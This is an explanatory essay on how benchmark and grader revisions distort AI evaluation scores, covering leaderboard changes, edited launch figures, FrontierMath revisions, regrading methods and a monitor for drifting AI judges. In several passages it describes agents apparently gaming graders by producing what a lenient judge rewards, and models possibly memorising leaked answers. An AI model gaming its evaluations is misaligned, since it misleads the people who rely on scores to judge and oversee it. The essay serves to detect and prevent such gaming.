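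Human ratings come from outside the AI judge, so they are strong evidence that the changes were a correction. But Scale changed the judge and the questions together, and either change could have raised agreement with the human ratings. A clearer question is easier for any judge to answer as a person would. To separate the effects, Scale would have to test both the old and new judges with both the old and new questions.

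Better agreement also doesn't show how far scores moved or in which direction, because that depends on the balance between wrong passes and wrong failures.

MultiChallenge scores from before the update therefore can't be compared with scores from after it. Gupta and Siegel report higher scores across generations of models. Gemini's, for example, nearly doubled from its earliest model to its latest. These gains measure progress only if the new grader also scored the older models' replies.

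Gemini 3 Pro ranked first on the new leaderboard with 65.67, ahead of GPT-5.1 Thinking with 63.41. A Gemini judge may favour a Gemini model, as the experiments on preference leakage suggest, and the 2.3-point gap is small enough for such a bias to matter. The yes-or-no questions probably limit the bias because they leave less room for interpretation. Rescoring the answers with a judge from another company could test for it.

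### An index revised twice in a week

Artificial Analysis (2026) combines about ten tests into a single score for each model, called the Intelligence Index. In August 2026, the firm released version 4.1.1, which replaced the judges on three tests (GPT-4o, a Qwen model and a Gemini model) with GPT-5.6 Luna, chosen because it agreed well with people's verdicts. A fourth test got new task versions and a repaired grader. Most models' scores moved by less than a point, and the largest rise was 2.7 points.

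OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. On version 4.1.1, Astra scored about the same as GPT-5.6 Sol, the model it succeeded, and well behind Claude Fable 5.1. The next day, Artificial Analysis released version 4.2, which removed the science test GPQA Diamond because the best models were already scoring close to the maximum. It added GDP.pdf, a test of questions about long documents, and AA-Briefcase, a private test of office work that the firm had built.

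Version 4.3 followed within days. Artificial Analysis moved to a harder edition of Terminal-Bench, in which agents work through a command line, and replaced a test of banking support with a broader one on business software. The firm also changed the Terminal-Bench harness, according to a copy of its announcement in The Code. Astra and Fable 5.1 tied on this version.

The table takes its version 4.1.1 scores from OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*. Artificial Analysis gave the version 4.3 scores as whole numbers, so the changes are approximate.

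| Model | Version 4.1.1 | Version 4.3 | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 65.7 | 53 | −12.7 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 63.1 | 51 | −12.1 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 62.1 | 50 | −12.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 61.2 | 53 | −8.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 60.9 | 47 | −13.9 |

Every score fell, so this was not inflation in the ordinary sense. Astra caught up because its score fell less. Sol's score fell more than any other model's in the table, so the revisions didn't favour OpenAI's models as a group. But they made OpenAI's progress look larger, as Astra's lead over Sol grew from 0.3 points on version 4.1.1 to 4 points on version 4.2 and 6 points on version 4.3.

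Two tests account for some of Astra's recovery. It beat Fable 5.1 by about 7 points on both GDP.pdf and the new Terminal-Bench, and each test carries 10% of the weight, so together they moved the overall gap about 1.4 points in Astra's favor. Fable 5.1 led on AA-Briefcase, which moved the gap the other way. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra had done worse than Sol on the banking test the firm removed.

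The harness may also have mattered. In OpenAI's launch post, Astra led Fable 5.1 by 2.1 points on the same edition of Terminal-Bench, with 57.9% against 55.8%. Artificial Analysis measured a lead of 7.1 points, with 59.1% against 52.0%. Terminal-Bench has a weight of 10% in the index, so the 5-point difference between the two leads amounts to half a point on the index.

The firm says it had spent months building parts of version 5 and had deliberately kept the index stable through recent launches. It then decided models were advancing too fast to wait. It says each change "stands on its own merits", makes the tasks more like real work and makes the index harder to game. Tests with private questions or answers rose from about 20% of the index's weight in version 4.1 to 40% and then 45%.

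These are good reasons, and the same tests applied to every model. But the firm released the revisions after it had seen Astra's disappointing result. Picking the most favourable of several defensible mixes of tests would change the gap between two models, much as picking among rubric wordings raises a score. Nothing in the announcements suggests that the firm chose a mix this way, but a reader can't rule it out from the reasons alone, because there would have been good reasons for the other mixes too.

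Only a small part of these revisions can be classed as correction or inflation. For version 4.2, the firm fixed errors in the answer key of a long-document test and stopped counting slow but correct programs as failures on a science coding test. Anyone with the stored answers could check whether these changes made the verdicts more accurate. A new set of tasks changes what the index measures, and there are no old verdicts to compare with the new ones.

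An outside index, from Epoch AI, gives some support to the new order. *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* (Lee) reports index scores of 166 for Astra, 164 for Fable 5.1 and 162 for Sol. On software engineering alone, Fable 5.1 leads Astra by 167 to 164. The index isn't a neutral standard, because Epoch AI also had to choose which benchmarks to combine, but a different organisation made those choices.

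A score can shift slightly even when the version number stays the same. On 4 September, Artificial Analysis gave Astra 33.2% on GDP.pdf and Sol 28.2%. Five days later, it gave them 31% and 27%. The change in Astra's score is worth about 0.2 points on the index.

Version 5.0 followed later in the autumn and again made new scores incomparable with earlier ones. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* lists nine tests in four equally weighted groups: knowledge work, coding, science and general ability. Tests marked as private now carry 60% of the weight. The firm dropped the science coding test, on which Fable 5.1 had beaten Astra, and a test of economically valuable work, on which Astra had done worse than Sol. It added Terminal-Bench Science with 15% of the weight. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 64.6% on that test and Fable 5.1 scored 52.6%, a lead worth 1.8 points on the index.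 The other new tests could offset that lead.

Private tests make it harder for developers to train on the answers, but also harder for outsiders to find faults like those people found in SWE-Bench Pro, whose public tasks anyone could read.

### OpenAI's changed launch figures

The scores reported in OpenAI's launch post for Astra changed after publication. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, compared copies of the post saved by the Internet Archive. OpenAI published the post shortly after 2 p.m. Eastern time on 3 September, withdrew it and put it back later that afternoon. It told Forlini that it couldn't disclose why it had withdrawn the post, but that the reason had nothing to do with the scores.

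The table adds the figures from a later version of the post. The hallucination rate measures how often a model makes things up, so lower is better.

| Figure | First saved copy | Changed to | Later version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination rate, Astra | 4.2% | 2% | 4.2% |
| Hallucination rate, Sol | 12.2% | 9.4% | 12.2% |
| FrontierMath Tier 4, Fable 5.1 | 87.8% | 78% | 87.8% |
| FrontierMath Tier 4, Sol | 83% | 80.5% | 83% |
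| ExploitBench on recent flaws, Sol | 5.5% | 11.5% | 5.5% |
| HealthBench Professional, Fable 5.1 | 56.6% | 58.1% | 58.1% |
| HealthBench Professional, Opus 5 | 54.5% | 56.4% | 56.4% |

The FrontierMath change helped Astra most. Astra's score on this set of hard mathematics problems stayed at 97.6%, but Fable 5.1's fell from 87.8% to 78%, which doubled Astra's lead from 9.8 to 19.6 points. By the next day, OpenAI had put Fable 5.1 at 83%, and it later restored the original figure. A definition based only on rising scores would miss this kind of change, because Astra's advantage came from lowering a rival's score.

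Other edits disadvantaged Astra or made little difference. The HealthBench changes raised the scores of two Anthropic models. The ExploitBench change doubled Sol's score, which reduced Astra's lead. The hallucination change halved Astra's rate, but the gap between Astra and Sol shrank slightly, from 8 points to 7.4.

OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluations have noise of a few percentage points, depending on the exact model version, scaffold and run. It said it had made fixes so that the numbers would be its "best estimate of available model performance". It gave a specific reason for changing one figure, Sol's 11.5%, which came from a reasoning level that customers couldn't buy. Going back to 5.5% is a correction by OpenAI's own standard, because the post was supposed to describe models that people can use.

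Noise could plausibly explain some of the other changes. The FrontierMath percentages fit a set of 41 problems, of which Astra solved 40. Fable 5.1's drop would then be four problems, and two runs of the same model might differ by that much. But Forlini notes that rivals' scores usually come from published leaderboards. If that was true here, the changes came from choosing a different published figure, not from noise between OpenAI's own runs.

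Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, researchers at Stanford, told Forlini that developers can quickly rerun a test under different conditions and publish the better result, a practice known as benchmaxxing. They also complained that OpenAI's technical document on Astra gave hardly any details of the hallucination test, not even the number of questions. Without that number, outsiders cannot tell whether a change from 4.2% to 2% is larger than chance would produce.

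Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at the data company Snorkel AI, was not surprised by the changes. He said the model version, settings, harness and grading are usually still changing in the last days before a launch. He would like companies to report what changed whenever they revise a score. This explains changes before publication better than it explains figures that changed after publication and then changed back.

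The reversals are evidence against a lasting attempt to inflate Astra's results. But the altered figures were online when most readers could first open the post, and without the archived copies, nobody outside OpenAI could have reconstructed the edits.

A much larger difference came from the harness. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games, OpenAI reported 99.9% for Astra and 7.8% for Sol. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, got 62.7% for Astra with its standard harness and 99.9% with one that preserved the model's reasoning between requests, according to TNW. Sol's 7.8% came from the standard harness, so the like-for-like comparison is 62.7% against 7.8%, which is still a very large gain. OpenAI says in a footnote to its post that Astra used its own harness, but the table puts 99.9% and 7.8% side by side.

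Astra also had help on FrontierCode 1.1 from a message in which OpenAI told it to avoid unrelated clean-up and unnecessary complexity. OpenAI said it hadn't optimised the message for the test. On the main set, Astra scored 53.3% with the message and Opus 5 scored 53.4% without one, but only Astra had been told what a maintainer wants.

### What separates the cases

The cases differ most in what an outsider can check.

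| Change | Reason given before the results | Evidence from outside the grader | Same treatment for every model | Old and new scores together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified retired | No | Engineers' reviews | Yes | No corrected scores |
| SWE-Bench Pro recommendation withdrawn | Not by OpenAI, but critics had raised the faults in February | Engineers' reviews and an outside audit | Yes | No corrected scores |
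| MultiChallenge update | Unclear | Human ratings | Yes, on the new leaderboard | No |
| Artificial Analysis 4.1.1 | Unclear | Human verdicts on the new judge | Yes | Partly: typical and largest changes |
| Artificial Analysis 4.2 and 4.3 | Only by the firm's account of its plans | Little, though Epoch AI's index roughly agrees | Yes | No |
| OpenAI's launch figures | No | Little | No | No, only in archived copies |

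Outside evidence is the most direct test of a correction because the definition of a correction depends on it. The case against SWE-Bench Pro therefore holds up despite the awkward timing. An engineer can open the task, see that the instructions specify one space and the test requires two, and reach the same conclusion regardless of OpenAI's motives.

Stating the reason for a change before seeing the results helps prevent a company from examining tests selectively. Outside evidence can't do this, because reviewers can confirm every fault in a test without knowing how many other tests the company didn't examine. The reason also has to be specific. For example, the rule "We will replace any test on which the best model scores above 95%" would have determined when to replace GPQA Diamond, regardless of which company had just launched a model.

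It is hard to treat all models equally in an evaluation. Artificial Analysis removed its banking test for every model, which helped the models that had done badly on it. The problem is less obvious in OpenAI's health scores. OpenAI ran the Claude models itself, with GPT-5.4 as the judge. When Fable 5.1's provider refused a request, OpenAI used Opus 5's answer instead, though another tester could reasonably have counted the refusal as a failure.

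Publishing both scores is the only one of these practices that lets readers see how much the change affected scores. It doesn't prove that the new score is better, and it takes more work when a test has new tasks, because every model has to run again. ARC Prize now plans to report results from both harnesses. A reader who sees 62.7% and 99.9% together can decide which harness is closer to the intended use, and won't mistake the 37-point difference for progress from one model to the next.

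## Telling a better agent from a changed measurement

ARC Prize could measure the effect of its harness because it ran the same model both ways. The support team can do the same with its grader if it has kept March's rubric and judge and the run records from March and April. It would grade each month's attempts with both months' graders.

| | March's grader | April's grader |
|---|---|---|
| March's agent | 40% | 52% |
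| April's agent | 43% | 56% |

Until now, the team has seen only the 40 and the 56. The top row shows that April's grader adds 12 points to work that March's agent had already finished. The first column shows that April's agent adds 3 points when the grader stays the same. Those two effects make 15 points, and the last point is the interaction, the extra gain that appears only when both changes happen together:

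interaction = 56 − 52 − 43 + 40 = 1

The team could also have compared the changes in the other order, which attributes 4 points of the rise to the agent and 13 to the grader. The order hardly matters here, because the grader accounts for at least three-quarters of the rise either way.

The interaction between agent and grader is sometimes large. Suppose March's agent scored 40% under the old grader and 42% under the new one, while April's scored 41% and 56%. The interaction would be 13 points of the 16-point gain, and would appear only when the new agent and the new grader were used together. The agent may have learned to produce whatever the new grader rewards, or the old grader may have been unable to recognise better work. The four scores are consistent with either explanation, so someone who knows the task has to read the attempts.

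The 12 points also combine the effects of two changes, because the team reworded its rubric and replaced its judge. The team could separate these effects by grading March's attempts with the new rubric and the old judge. If those attempts scored 47%, the rubric would account for 7 points and the judge for the other 5.

This assumes that the tasks and the harness stayed the same. If April's agent also ran in a new harness, the 3 points combine the effects of the agent and the harness, and the team would have to run March's agent in the new harness to separate them.

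### Regrading, and how sure the team can be

Regrading stored answers can fix a grading error, but if the task itself was wrong, the agent has to be run again. Epoch AI had to correct both kinds of error in FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems. According to the changelog in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, the grader had mishandled one problem, so in January 2026 the group regraded the stored answers and credited five model configurations whose answers were correct. Another problem had been misstated, so Epoch AI had to run models on the corrected version. It did this only for models that had scored over 10% on the tier, which was a sensible way to limit the reruns, though a weaker model might have lost a point it deserved.

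Because both graders score the same attempts, the team can look at the verdicts that changed instead of comparing two separate percentages. Suppose April's grader passes 14 of March's failed attempts and fails 2 that had passed. With b verdicts changing one way and c the other, among n attempts:

standard error of the difference = √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

The standard error of the paired difference is 3.8 points, so a 12-point difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. If the team treated the 40% and the 52% as results from two unrelated samples, the standard error would be 7.0 points, and the same difference could be due to chance.

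The 3-point gain attributed to the agent is much less certain. The two agents tried the same tasks, so the team can pair their results by task, but each agent made its own attempts, so luck still affects the difference. If April's agent passed 15 tasks that March's had failed and failed 12 that March's had passed, the standard error is 5.2 points and the 95% confidence interval runs from about −7 to 13. The team has good evidence that the grader raised the score but almost none that the agent improved. If the agents' results differ this often, the team would need about 2,300 tasks for an 80% chance of detecting a true 3-point gain. Having each agent try each task several times would also help, by averaging out some of the luck.

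Judges also add noise. If 7 of 100 verdicts flip at random when the same judge grades the same work again, the score typically moves by 2.6 points. The team should have March's judge regrade March's attempts before it attributes a small difference to the new judge. If the regraded score is 50% instead of something near 40%, the provider has probably changed the model behind the old name.

### When the old judge is gone

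Providers retire models, so March's judge may no longer be available. The team can still fill three of the four cells, because it has March's verdicts on file and can run the new judge on March's attempts. It can then compare the agents under the new grader, where March's scored 52% and April's 56%, and see that the new grader added 12 points to March's score. It can't tell whether April's agent would also have done better under the old grader, so it can't check for an interaction between agent and grader.

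The missing cell matters most if the agent was tuned against the new judge. In that case, people should label some attempts from both months. If the team already has human labels showing how often each judge erred on each agent's work, the error-rate correction can estimate each month's true pass rate.

Missing run records are a bigger problem. For example, if the team kept a transcript but not the final state of the database, it can't apply a new criterion about the refunded amount. The team can rerun March's agent if the underlying model is still available. If it isn't, and nobody labelled the old attempts, the scores from before and after the change belong to two separate series.

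### Warning signs

Outsiders rarely have the run records, and a team may not know that its grader has changed. In either case, the signs in this table can show where to look, although each also has an innocent explanation.

| Sign | Why it is suspicious | Innocent explanation | Check that decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| The score jumps on the date the grader changed | Editing a rubric doesn't improve an agent | A new agent came out the same day | Regrade attempts from before the date with both graders |
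| Unchanged reference agents rise too | Nobody worked on them | A host fixed a fault, or the harness improved | Regrade their old attempts; if those scores hold still, examine the harness |
| Judged criteria rise while factual ones stay flat | Only the criteria that depend on a judge's opinion moved | The team worked on tone or clarity | Have people rate old and new replies without knowing which is which |
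| Gains bunch at the pass threshold | A lower threshold turns near misses into passes and leaves other attempts alone | Many attempts lacked the same small item, and the agent now supplies it | Compare all the scores, then read the attempts that crossed |
| Scores collapse onto one value | The judge may no longer tell good work from bad | The attempts really are equally good | Give the judge work already known to be good or bad |
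| The score covers fewer tasks | Dropping failures raises a pass rate | The dropped tasks were broken | Recalculate both scores on the tasks they share |
| The gain is absent under a stronger judge or blind human review | A more careful reader sees no improvement | The sample is small, or the reviewers used a different standard | Have experts apply one rubric to a larger blind sample |
| Scores rise on public tasks but not on private ones | The agent may have seen the public answers | The private tasks are harder, or there are few of them | See whether older agents show the same gap |
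| A do-nothing agent scores above zero | The grader credits work that nobody did | Doing nothing is sometimes correct | Read the tasks it passed |

A team can easily keep a reference agent, such as January's version, and rerun it unchanged every month. If its score goes from 38% in March to 49% in April, something other than work on the agent added 11 points. That leaves 5 points of the 16-point gain to credit to the new version. This estimate is rough because it assumes the new grader raises both agents' scores equally, but a lenient judge usually adds more to a weaker agent's score.

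To check for bunching just above the pass mark, the team needs the scores behind the passes and failures. Suppose the pass mark is 80 out of 100 and the agent makes 100 attempts each month. Between March and April, the number of attempts scoring 75–79 falls from 14 to 2, the number scoring 80–84 rises from 6 to 18, and the other scores stay the same. The pass rate rises by 12 points, but the average score barely moves. If the agent had learned to look up orders it used to guess about, it would probably also have turned some of the attempts that scored 40 into passes.

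Rescoring with a stronger judge is the quickest check, but that judge may make some of the same errors as the first, as happened in Zhou's mathematics experiments. Human review is slower but more independent. The team mixes attempts from both months, removes dates and version names, and asks experts to apply a single rubric. The experts can start with the 16 attempts from March on which the two graders disagree, since those verdicts produce the whole 12-point difference. They also need to read a sample of the others, because both graders may make the same mistake.

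Small private sets can mislead. OpenAI funded FrontierMath and could see 28 of the 48 unpublished problems in Tier 4, while Epoch AI withheld the other 20. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of the problems OpenAI could see and 55% of those it couldn't, the opposite of what leaked answers would produce. On the easier tiers, the model did better on the problems that weren't withheld, by 52% to 42%. Neither gap was statistically significant, so even a 30-point gap can be weak evidence when one group has only 20 problems.

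Changing the whole test can also widen the gap between two models' scores. When Artificial Analysis moved most of its index to private tasks, the best model's lead over the best open model grew from 3 points to 12, according to IT之家's *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线*. The new version also gave more weight to long agent tasks, so the move to private tasks may not explain the whole increase.

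Some of the support team's tasks may ask for a refund that the shop's policy forbids. An agent that does nothing leaves the database in the right state on these tasks, so it deserves to pass if the rubric checks only the database. If 8 of 100 tasks are like this and the do-nothing agent scores 15%, 7 of its passes are grading errors. This agent is also a good reference because it can't improve, so any rise in its score on the same tasks must come from a change in the test.

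### Li's method for catching a changed judge

All these checks depend on somebody becoming suspicious. Li designed a method in June 2026 that runs continuously and attributes a change either to the product or to its judge. In the set-up, a cheap judge scores every item the product generates and a strong judge scores about 30% of them. A main monitor combines the two and raises an alarm when quality falls below its usual level. A judge that has become harsher would set off the same alarm, so Li adds a second monitor:

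1. Before monitoring starts, people score 200 fixed items, the anchor set. Neither the items nor the human scores ever change.
2. The original judge scores all the anchors. Its average gap from the human scores becomes the baseline.
3. During monitoring, the current judge rescores one randomly chosen anchor for every five new items.
4. The monitor keeps a running total of the evidence that the gap has moved away from the baseline, and raises an alarm when the total passes a threshold.
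5. If the main monitor raises an alarm, the team waits for a set number of items, the guard window, to see whether the anchor monitor does too. If it does, or already has, the method blames the judge. Otherwise it blames the product.

The total in step 4 works like a gambler's winnings. It starts at 1, and each rescored anchor multiplies it. To look for leniency, with the gap g rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, a baseline q and a bet λ chosen before the new score arrives:

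new total = old total × (1 + λ(g − q))

A second total, with the sign of (g − q) reversed, is used to detect harshness. If the judge hasn't changed, g averages q and the multiplier averages 1, so the total doesn't tend to grow. The mathematician Jean Ville proved that such a total has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching 100. Li's chat data has five quality ratings, each tracked in two directions, so there are ten totals. With the threshold at 100, the chance that any of them ever gives a false alarm is at most 10%.

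Suppose the baseline is 0.50, the judge becomes more lenient so that every gap is 0.55, and λ is 1. The total grows by 5% with each anchor and passes 100 at the 95th, after 475 new items. Real gaps vary from anchor to anchor, so the total rises and falls on the way to 100.

Teams more often use a rolling test. After each new score, they compare the latest batch with the baseline and raise an alarm if the difference is significant at the 5% level. Each test has a 5% risk of a false alarm, and the chance of at least one false alarm grows as the team repeats the test hundreds of times.

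The guard window is needed because a harsher judge can trigger the main monitor before the anchor monitor. The harsher judge lowers the product's scores and the anchors' scores at once, but the main monitor receives more of the judge's verdicts. If the main monitor raises its alarm at item 700 and the window is 300 items, the team waits until item 1,000 before blaming the product.

The method separates the two causes because the anchor items and their human scores date from before monitoring began. If the product gets worse or starts writing longer replies, the anchor calculation doesn't change. Only the judge, including its prompt, can differ from one rescoring to the next.

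Li tested this on simulated streams of 1,200 items. The change came at item 300 and was either the switch to a more lenient Gemini version or the stricter prompt, both described earlier.

| Result | Chat answers | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| New judge version detected | 60 of 60 | 50 of 60 |
| Strict prompt blamed on the judge, window of 300 | 110 of 120 | 120 of 120 |
| Strict prompt blamed on the judge, window of 50 | 91 of 120 | 115 of 120 |
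| False alarms when nothing changed, rolling test | 75% | 67% |
| False alarms when nothing changed, Li's anchor monitor | 3% | 3% |

These results required many anchors. With 50 anchors, and one rescored for every 20 new items, the monitor detected the new version in only 4 of 60 streams. Even the full set-up took a median of 498 items to detect it in the chat data. The whole system cost about 64% as much as having the strong judge score everything.

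In half of the 120 strict-prompt streams, the product had got worse as well, and Li still counted "judge" as the right answer. The method deliberately stops once it blames the judge, on the grounds that nobody can trust the main alarm until the judge is fixed. A team that took "judge" to mean its product was fine would therefore have been wrong in 53 of the 110 streams with correct attributions. When only the product got worse, the main monitor caught it in 41 of 60 chat streams and missed it in 17. In the other two, the method wrongly blamed the judge.

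The main monitor addresses falls in quality, but the support team's score went up. The anchor monitor checks for changes in both directions, so it could have warned the team about a more lenient judge in April. But it tracks average gaps, which could stay the same if a judge became more lenient on some work and harsher on other work, much as the shifts in the newer Gemma partly cancelled. Li also pools all topics, which makes a change in only one kind of task harder to detect. People's standards may also change over time, in which case the old labels need replacing.

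The anchors also can't reveal gaming, because an unchanged judge gives them the same verdicts even if the agent learns to write explanations that the judge wrongly accepts.

### Gains that no lenient judge could produce

Some results don't depend on anyone's opinion of the work. When an agent writes a proof in Lean, a computer checks every step, so a proof with a missing step fails however well it reads. In 2026 an internal version of GPT-6 Astra solved ten open problems, at a token cost of about 2,000 dollars, and then put each argument into Lean. thezvi's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* lists the results, which include a disproof of Connes's rigidity conjecture and a construction of a non-sofic group, whose existence had been a central question in group theory.

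Lean checks the proof, but people still have to confirm that the formal statement means what the announcement says it means. This is much less work than judging the proof themselves.

The ten proofs are excellent evidence of what Astra can do, but weaker evidence of how far it surpasses earlier models, because nobody had yet given those models the same problems. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable later proved the existence of non-sofic groups too, through their ordinary chat interfaces. The Intrinsic Perspective's *But Dumbo could already fly?* raises this objection about an earlier result, an OpenAI model's disproof of an 80-year-old geometry conjecture by Paul Erdős. It argues that someone has to try the old models on the same problem to show that a new one is better, and a mathematician got the publicly available ChatGPT 5.5 Pro to reproduce the disproof.

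The announcement filled only the new agent's row of the two-by-two test. The later attempts are an imperfect control, because knowing that a problem can be solved and which way the answer goes makes it easier to solve. OpenAI had also tried other major problems without success, so a fair comparison would count failed attempts for every model.

Forecasts are another case, because they are scored against what happens. One common measure is the squared error, where lower is better. An agent that gives an event an 80% chance scores (1 − 0.8)² = 0.04 if it happens and 0.8² = 0.64 if it doesn't. Phrasing a forecast more confidently can't improve the score unless the agent also changes the probability. The questions people write may still be easier one month than the next, so two agents are comparable only if they forecast the same events.

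Exact-answer mathematics has the longest series of scores, and FrontierMath Tier 4 shows one of the steepest rises. Tier 4 is also a useful test case because Epoch AI corrected its problems while scores were rising.

### How much of FrontierMath's rise came from its revision?

FrontierMath Tier 4 began with 50 problems, most of them written by professors and postdocs who spent weeks on the research behind each one. The agent submits a short program that returns its answer and gets the point only if the answer is correct. The best score was about 5% when the tier launched in July 2025, according to *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (henry, 2026), an article in the Chinese outlet QbitAI. GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% in Epoch AI's run of August 2026.

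Between those two scores, on 12 June 2026, Epoch AI corrected 12 of the problems and removed 7, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026). That left 43 problems, of which 41 are private and count towards the score. Astra solved 40 of those 41, which gives its score of 97.6%.

More than half of the rise, at least 53 of about 93 points, can't come from the revision. Epoch AI corrected at most 12 of the 41 private problems, so at least 29 are unchanged. Astra missed only one problem in all, so it solved at least 28 of those. The old version had 48 private problems, so Astra would have scored at least 58% on it (28 of 48), even if it had failed every problem that Epoch AI later corrected or removed.

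Scores had also risen considerably before June. GPT-5.2 Pro reached 31% in January, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro solves math problems that stumped every AI model*. GPT-5.5 Pro reached 39.6% in April.

Two older models have scores on both versions, which allows a two-by-two comparison. The old-version scores are from Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* and OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5*. The new-version scores are from LLM Reference's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, which lists Epoch AI's data, and Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026).

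| Model | Old test | Revised test |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Pro | 12.5% | 19.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 35.4% | 72.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | At least 58% (calculated) | 97.6% |

GPT-5.5 scored 60 points higher on the revised test than GPT-5 Pro did on the old one. The revision added 7 points to GPT-5 Pro's score, and GPT-5.5 scored 23 points higher than GPT-5 Pro on the old test. The other 30 points come from the interaction between the two changes, since the revision added 37 points to GPT-5.5's score. The revision therefore accounts for 7 points of the rise if it is counted first, or 37 if the change of model is counted first.

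A faulty answer key would produce this pattern. It lowers an agent's score only on problems the agent would otherwise have gotten right, so the strongest agents lose the most. The corrections revealed part of GPT-5.5's ability that the old test had missed. A gamed grader could produce the same four numbers, but here mathematicians had reviewed the flagged problems one by one. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) introduced the revised test as showing "a significant increase in AI math capabilities". GPT-5.5 had not changed, so its score rose because the test measured its ability better.

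Even so, 37 points is about the most the revision could have added. GPT-5.5 solved 17 of the 48 old problems. If all 17 survived unchanged, and it had failed all 12 faulty problems but solved the corrected versions, it would have 29 of 41, or 71%. The reported score is slightly higher, and The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* puts it at about 75%. Luck or different settings probably contributed. The way Epoch AI looked for errors may also have favoured GPT-5.5. It used that model and Claude Opus 4.7 to flag suspicious problems before the mathematicians saw them, so errors that GPT-5.5 could spot were more likely to get fixed.

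GPT-5 Pro solved six problems in each of two runs on the old test and eight on the revised test, a 7-point gain. With so few successes, a difference of two problems could easily be chance. The model didn't solve the same six problems in both runs on the old test, and it solved eight different problems across the two.

The harness also changed. In November 2025, Epoch AI raised the number of tokens each model could use tenfold because models kept running out, so the 5% from July 2025 was measured under a tighter limit. Epoch AI ran GPT-5 Pro on the revised test in June 2026, after the increase. The right-hand column is therefore the best measure of progress. On the same problems, with the same evaluator, the score rose from 19.5% for a model released in October 2025 to 97.6% for one released 11 months later.

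The remaining concern is that Astra may have memorised answers, since OpenAI could see more than half of the old problems. Epoch AI withheld 20 of the old problems, and at least 13 of those must still be in the revised set. Astra missed only one problem in the whole set, so it solved at least 12 of the 13. If those problems are still withheld, leaked solutions can't explain that result.

Even when a problem has an exact answer, an agent can get it right without the reasoning the problem was meant to test. GPT-5.4 Pro solved one problem using a 2011 preprint that let it skip much of the intended work, and the problem's author hadn't known the preprint existed. Jay Pantone, who wrote the last problem to be solved, said that earlier models had looked for numerical shortcuts, whereas Astra's solution was close to his own. Someone has to read the agent's working to learn how it reached the answer.

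Epoch AI's next test closes that gap by requiring a proof. Burnham's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* describes 68 problems associated with Erdős, all open in August 2026, which an agent has to prove or disprove in Lean within a fixed budget. Astra solved 2 of the 68, according to henry. The fixed budget makes it harder to raise a score just by spending more. Once someone publishes a proof, the next model may have been trained on it, so later scores will need a different precaution.

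## Evaluation rules that hold up under pressure

The two-by-two test works only if a team has kept its old grader and run records, so the team has to decide to keep them before anyone questions the score. Most other precautions also have to be in place by then. The table lists six rules a team can adopt.

| Rule | Failure it prevents | Cost | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fix and version the grader before seeing results | Keeping whichever rubric or judge gives the best score | Known errors stay until the next version | The provider changes the judge without changing its name |
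| Require a written reason and a second reviewer for each grader change | Edits that seem right mainly because they raise the score | Hours of work for each edit | The reviewer approves everything |
| Separate the people who improve the agent from those who grade it | Graders who want a high score | Two groups have to learn the task | Both groups answer to a manager who wants to launch |
| Check facts with code and leave only the rest to a judge | Credit for confident but false claims | Someone has to write and maintain the checks | The code rejects good work that its author didn't foresee |
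| Keep a second grader that nobody tunes against | Agents that please only one judge | Extra grading | Both graders make the same mistakes |
| Publish old and new scores together when the version changes | Mistaking a changed test for a better agent | Running both versions for a while | The old judge is no longer available |

The grader's version has to specify the judge model, rubric, prompt and pass mark. *PReMISE* (2026), a method for auditing rubrics, treats one judge with two rubrics as two different evaluators, so a label such as "the Gemini judge" is too vague.

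A frozen grader keeps making the same mistakes. For example, freezing one of the overly strict tests that OpenAI found in SWE-Bench Pro would make its scores comparable without making them right. A reasonable compromise is to freeze the grader for, say, three months, log the errors people find, and fix them together in the next version. The log should include wrong passes as well as wrong failures, or the fixes will mostly raise the score.

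Code can determine whether an agent refunded the right amount, while AI judges still make many mistakes on individual criteria. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) tested judges on the work of research and coding agents and found substantial noise even in the verdicts of advanced models. Majority voting helped, but each extra vote added less. But a program checks only what someone wrote it to check. When METR asked maintainers to review patches, their acceptance rate was about 24 percentage points lower than the pass rate on the SWE-bench Verified tests, even after METR adjusted for the maintainers' inconsistency. Some of the rejected patches broke other code or didn't fix the problem, and others were just badly written.

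A second judge stays independent only if the team rarely acts on its scores. If the team rejects three versions because the second judge scored them badly, it has started selecting for that judge's scores too. The team could limit this by checking those scores only before a release. A small set of human verdicts is a better second judge than another AI model, because AI judges' errors are correlated.

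When a version changes, a notice is better than nothing. Epoch AI's page for SWE-bench Verified labels the test "Flawed" and mentions that Epoch upgraded its scaffold, but readers would need scores from both scaffolds to know how much the upgrade changed the results.

### A change record for one rubric edit

Suppose the support team's rubric requires the agent to ask for an email address and order number before issuing a refund. Someone notices that this rule fails runs where the customer had already signed in. The team drafts a new wording and tests it on stored runs before deciding whether to adopt it.

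| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Edit | The identity criterion also accepts a signed-in customer |
| Reason, written before regrading | Signing in already proves who the customer is |
| People | An engineer proposed the edit, and a support manager who doesn't work on the agent reviewed it |
| Stored runs | All 600 from the last six monthly tests, with the same judge |
| Verdicts flipped | 48 failures became passes, and 6 passes became failures |
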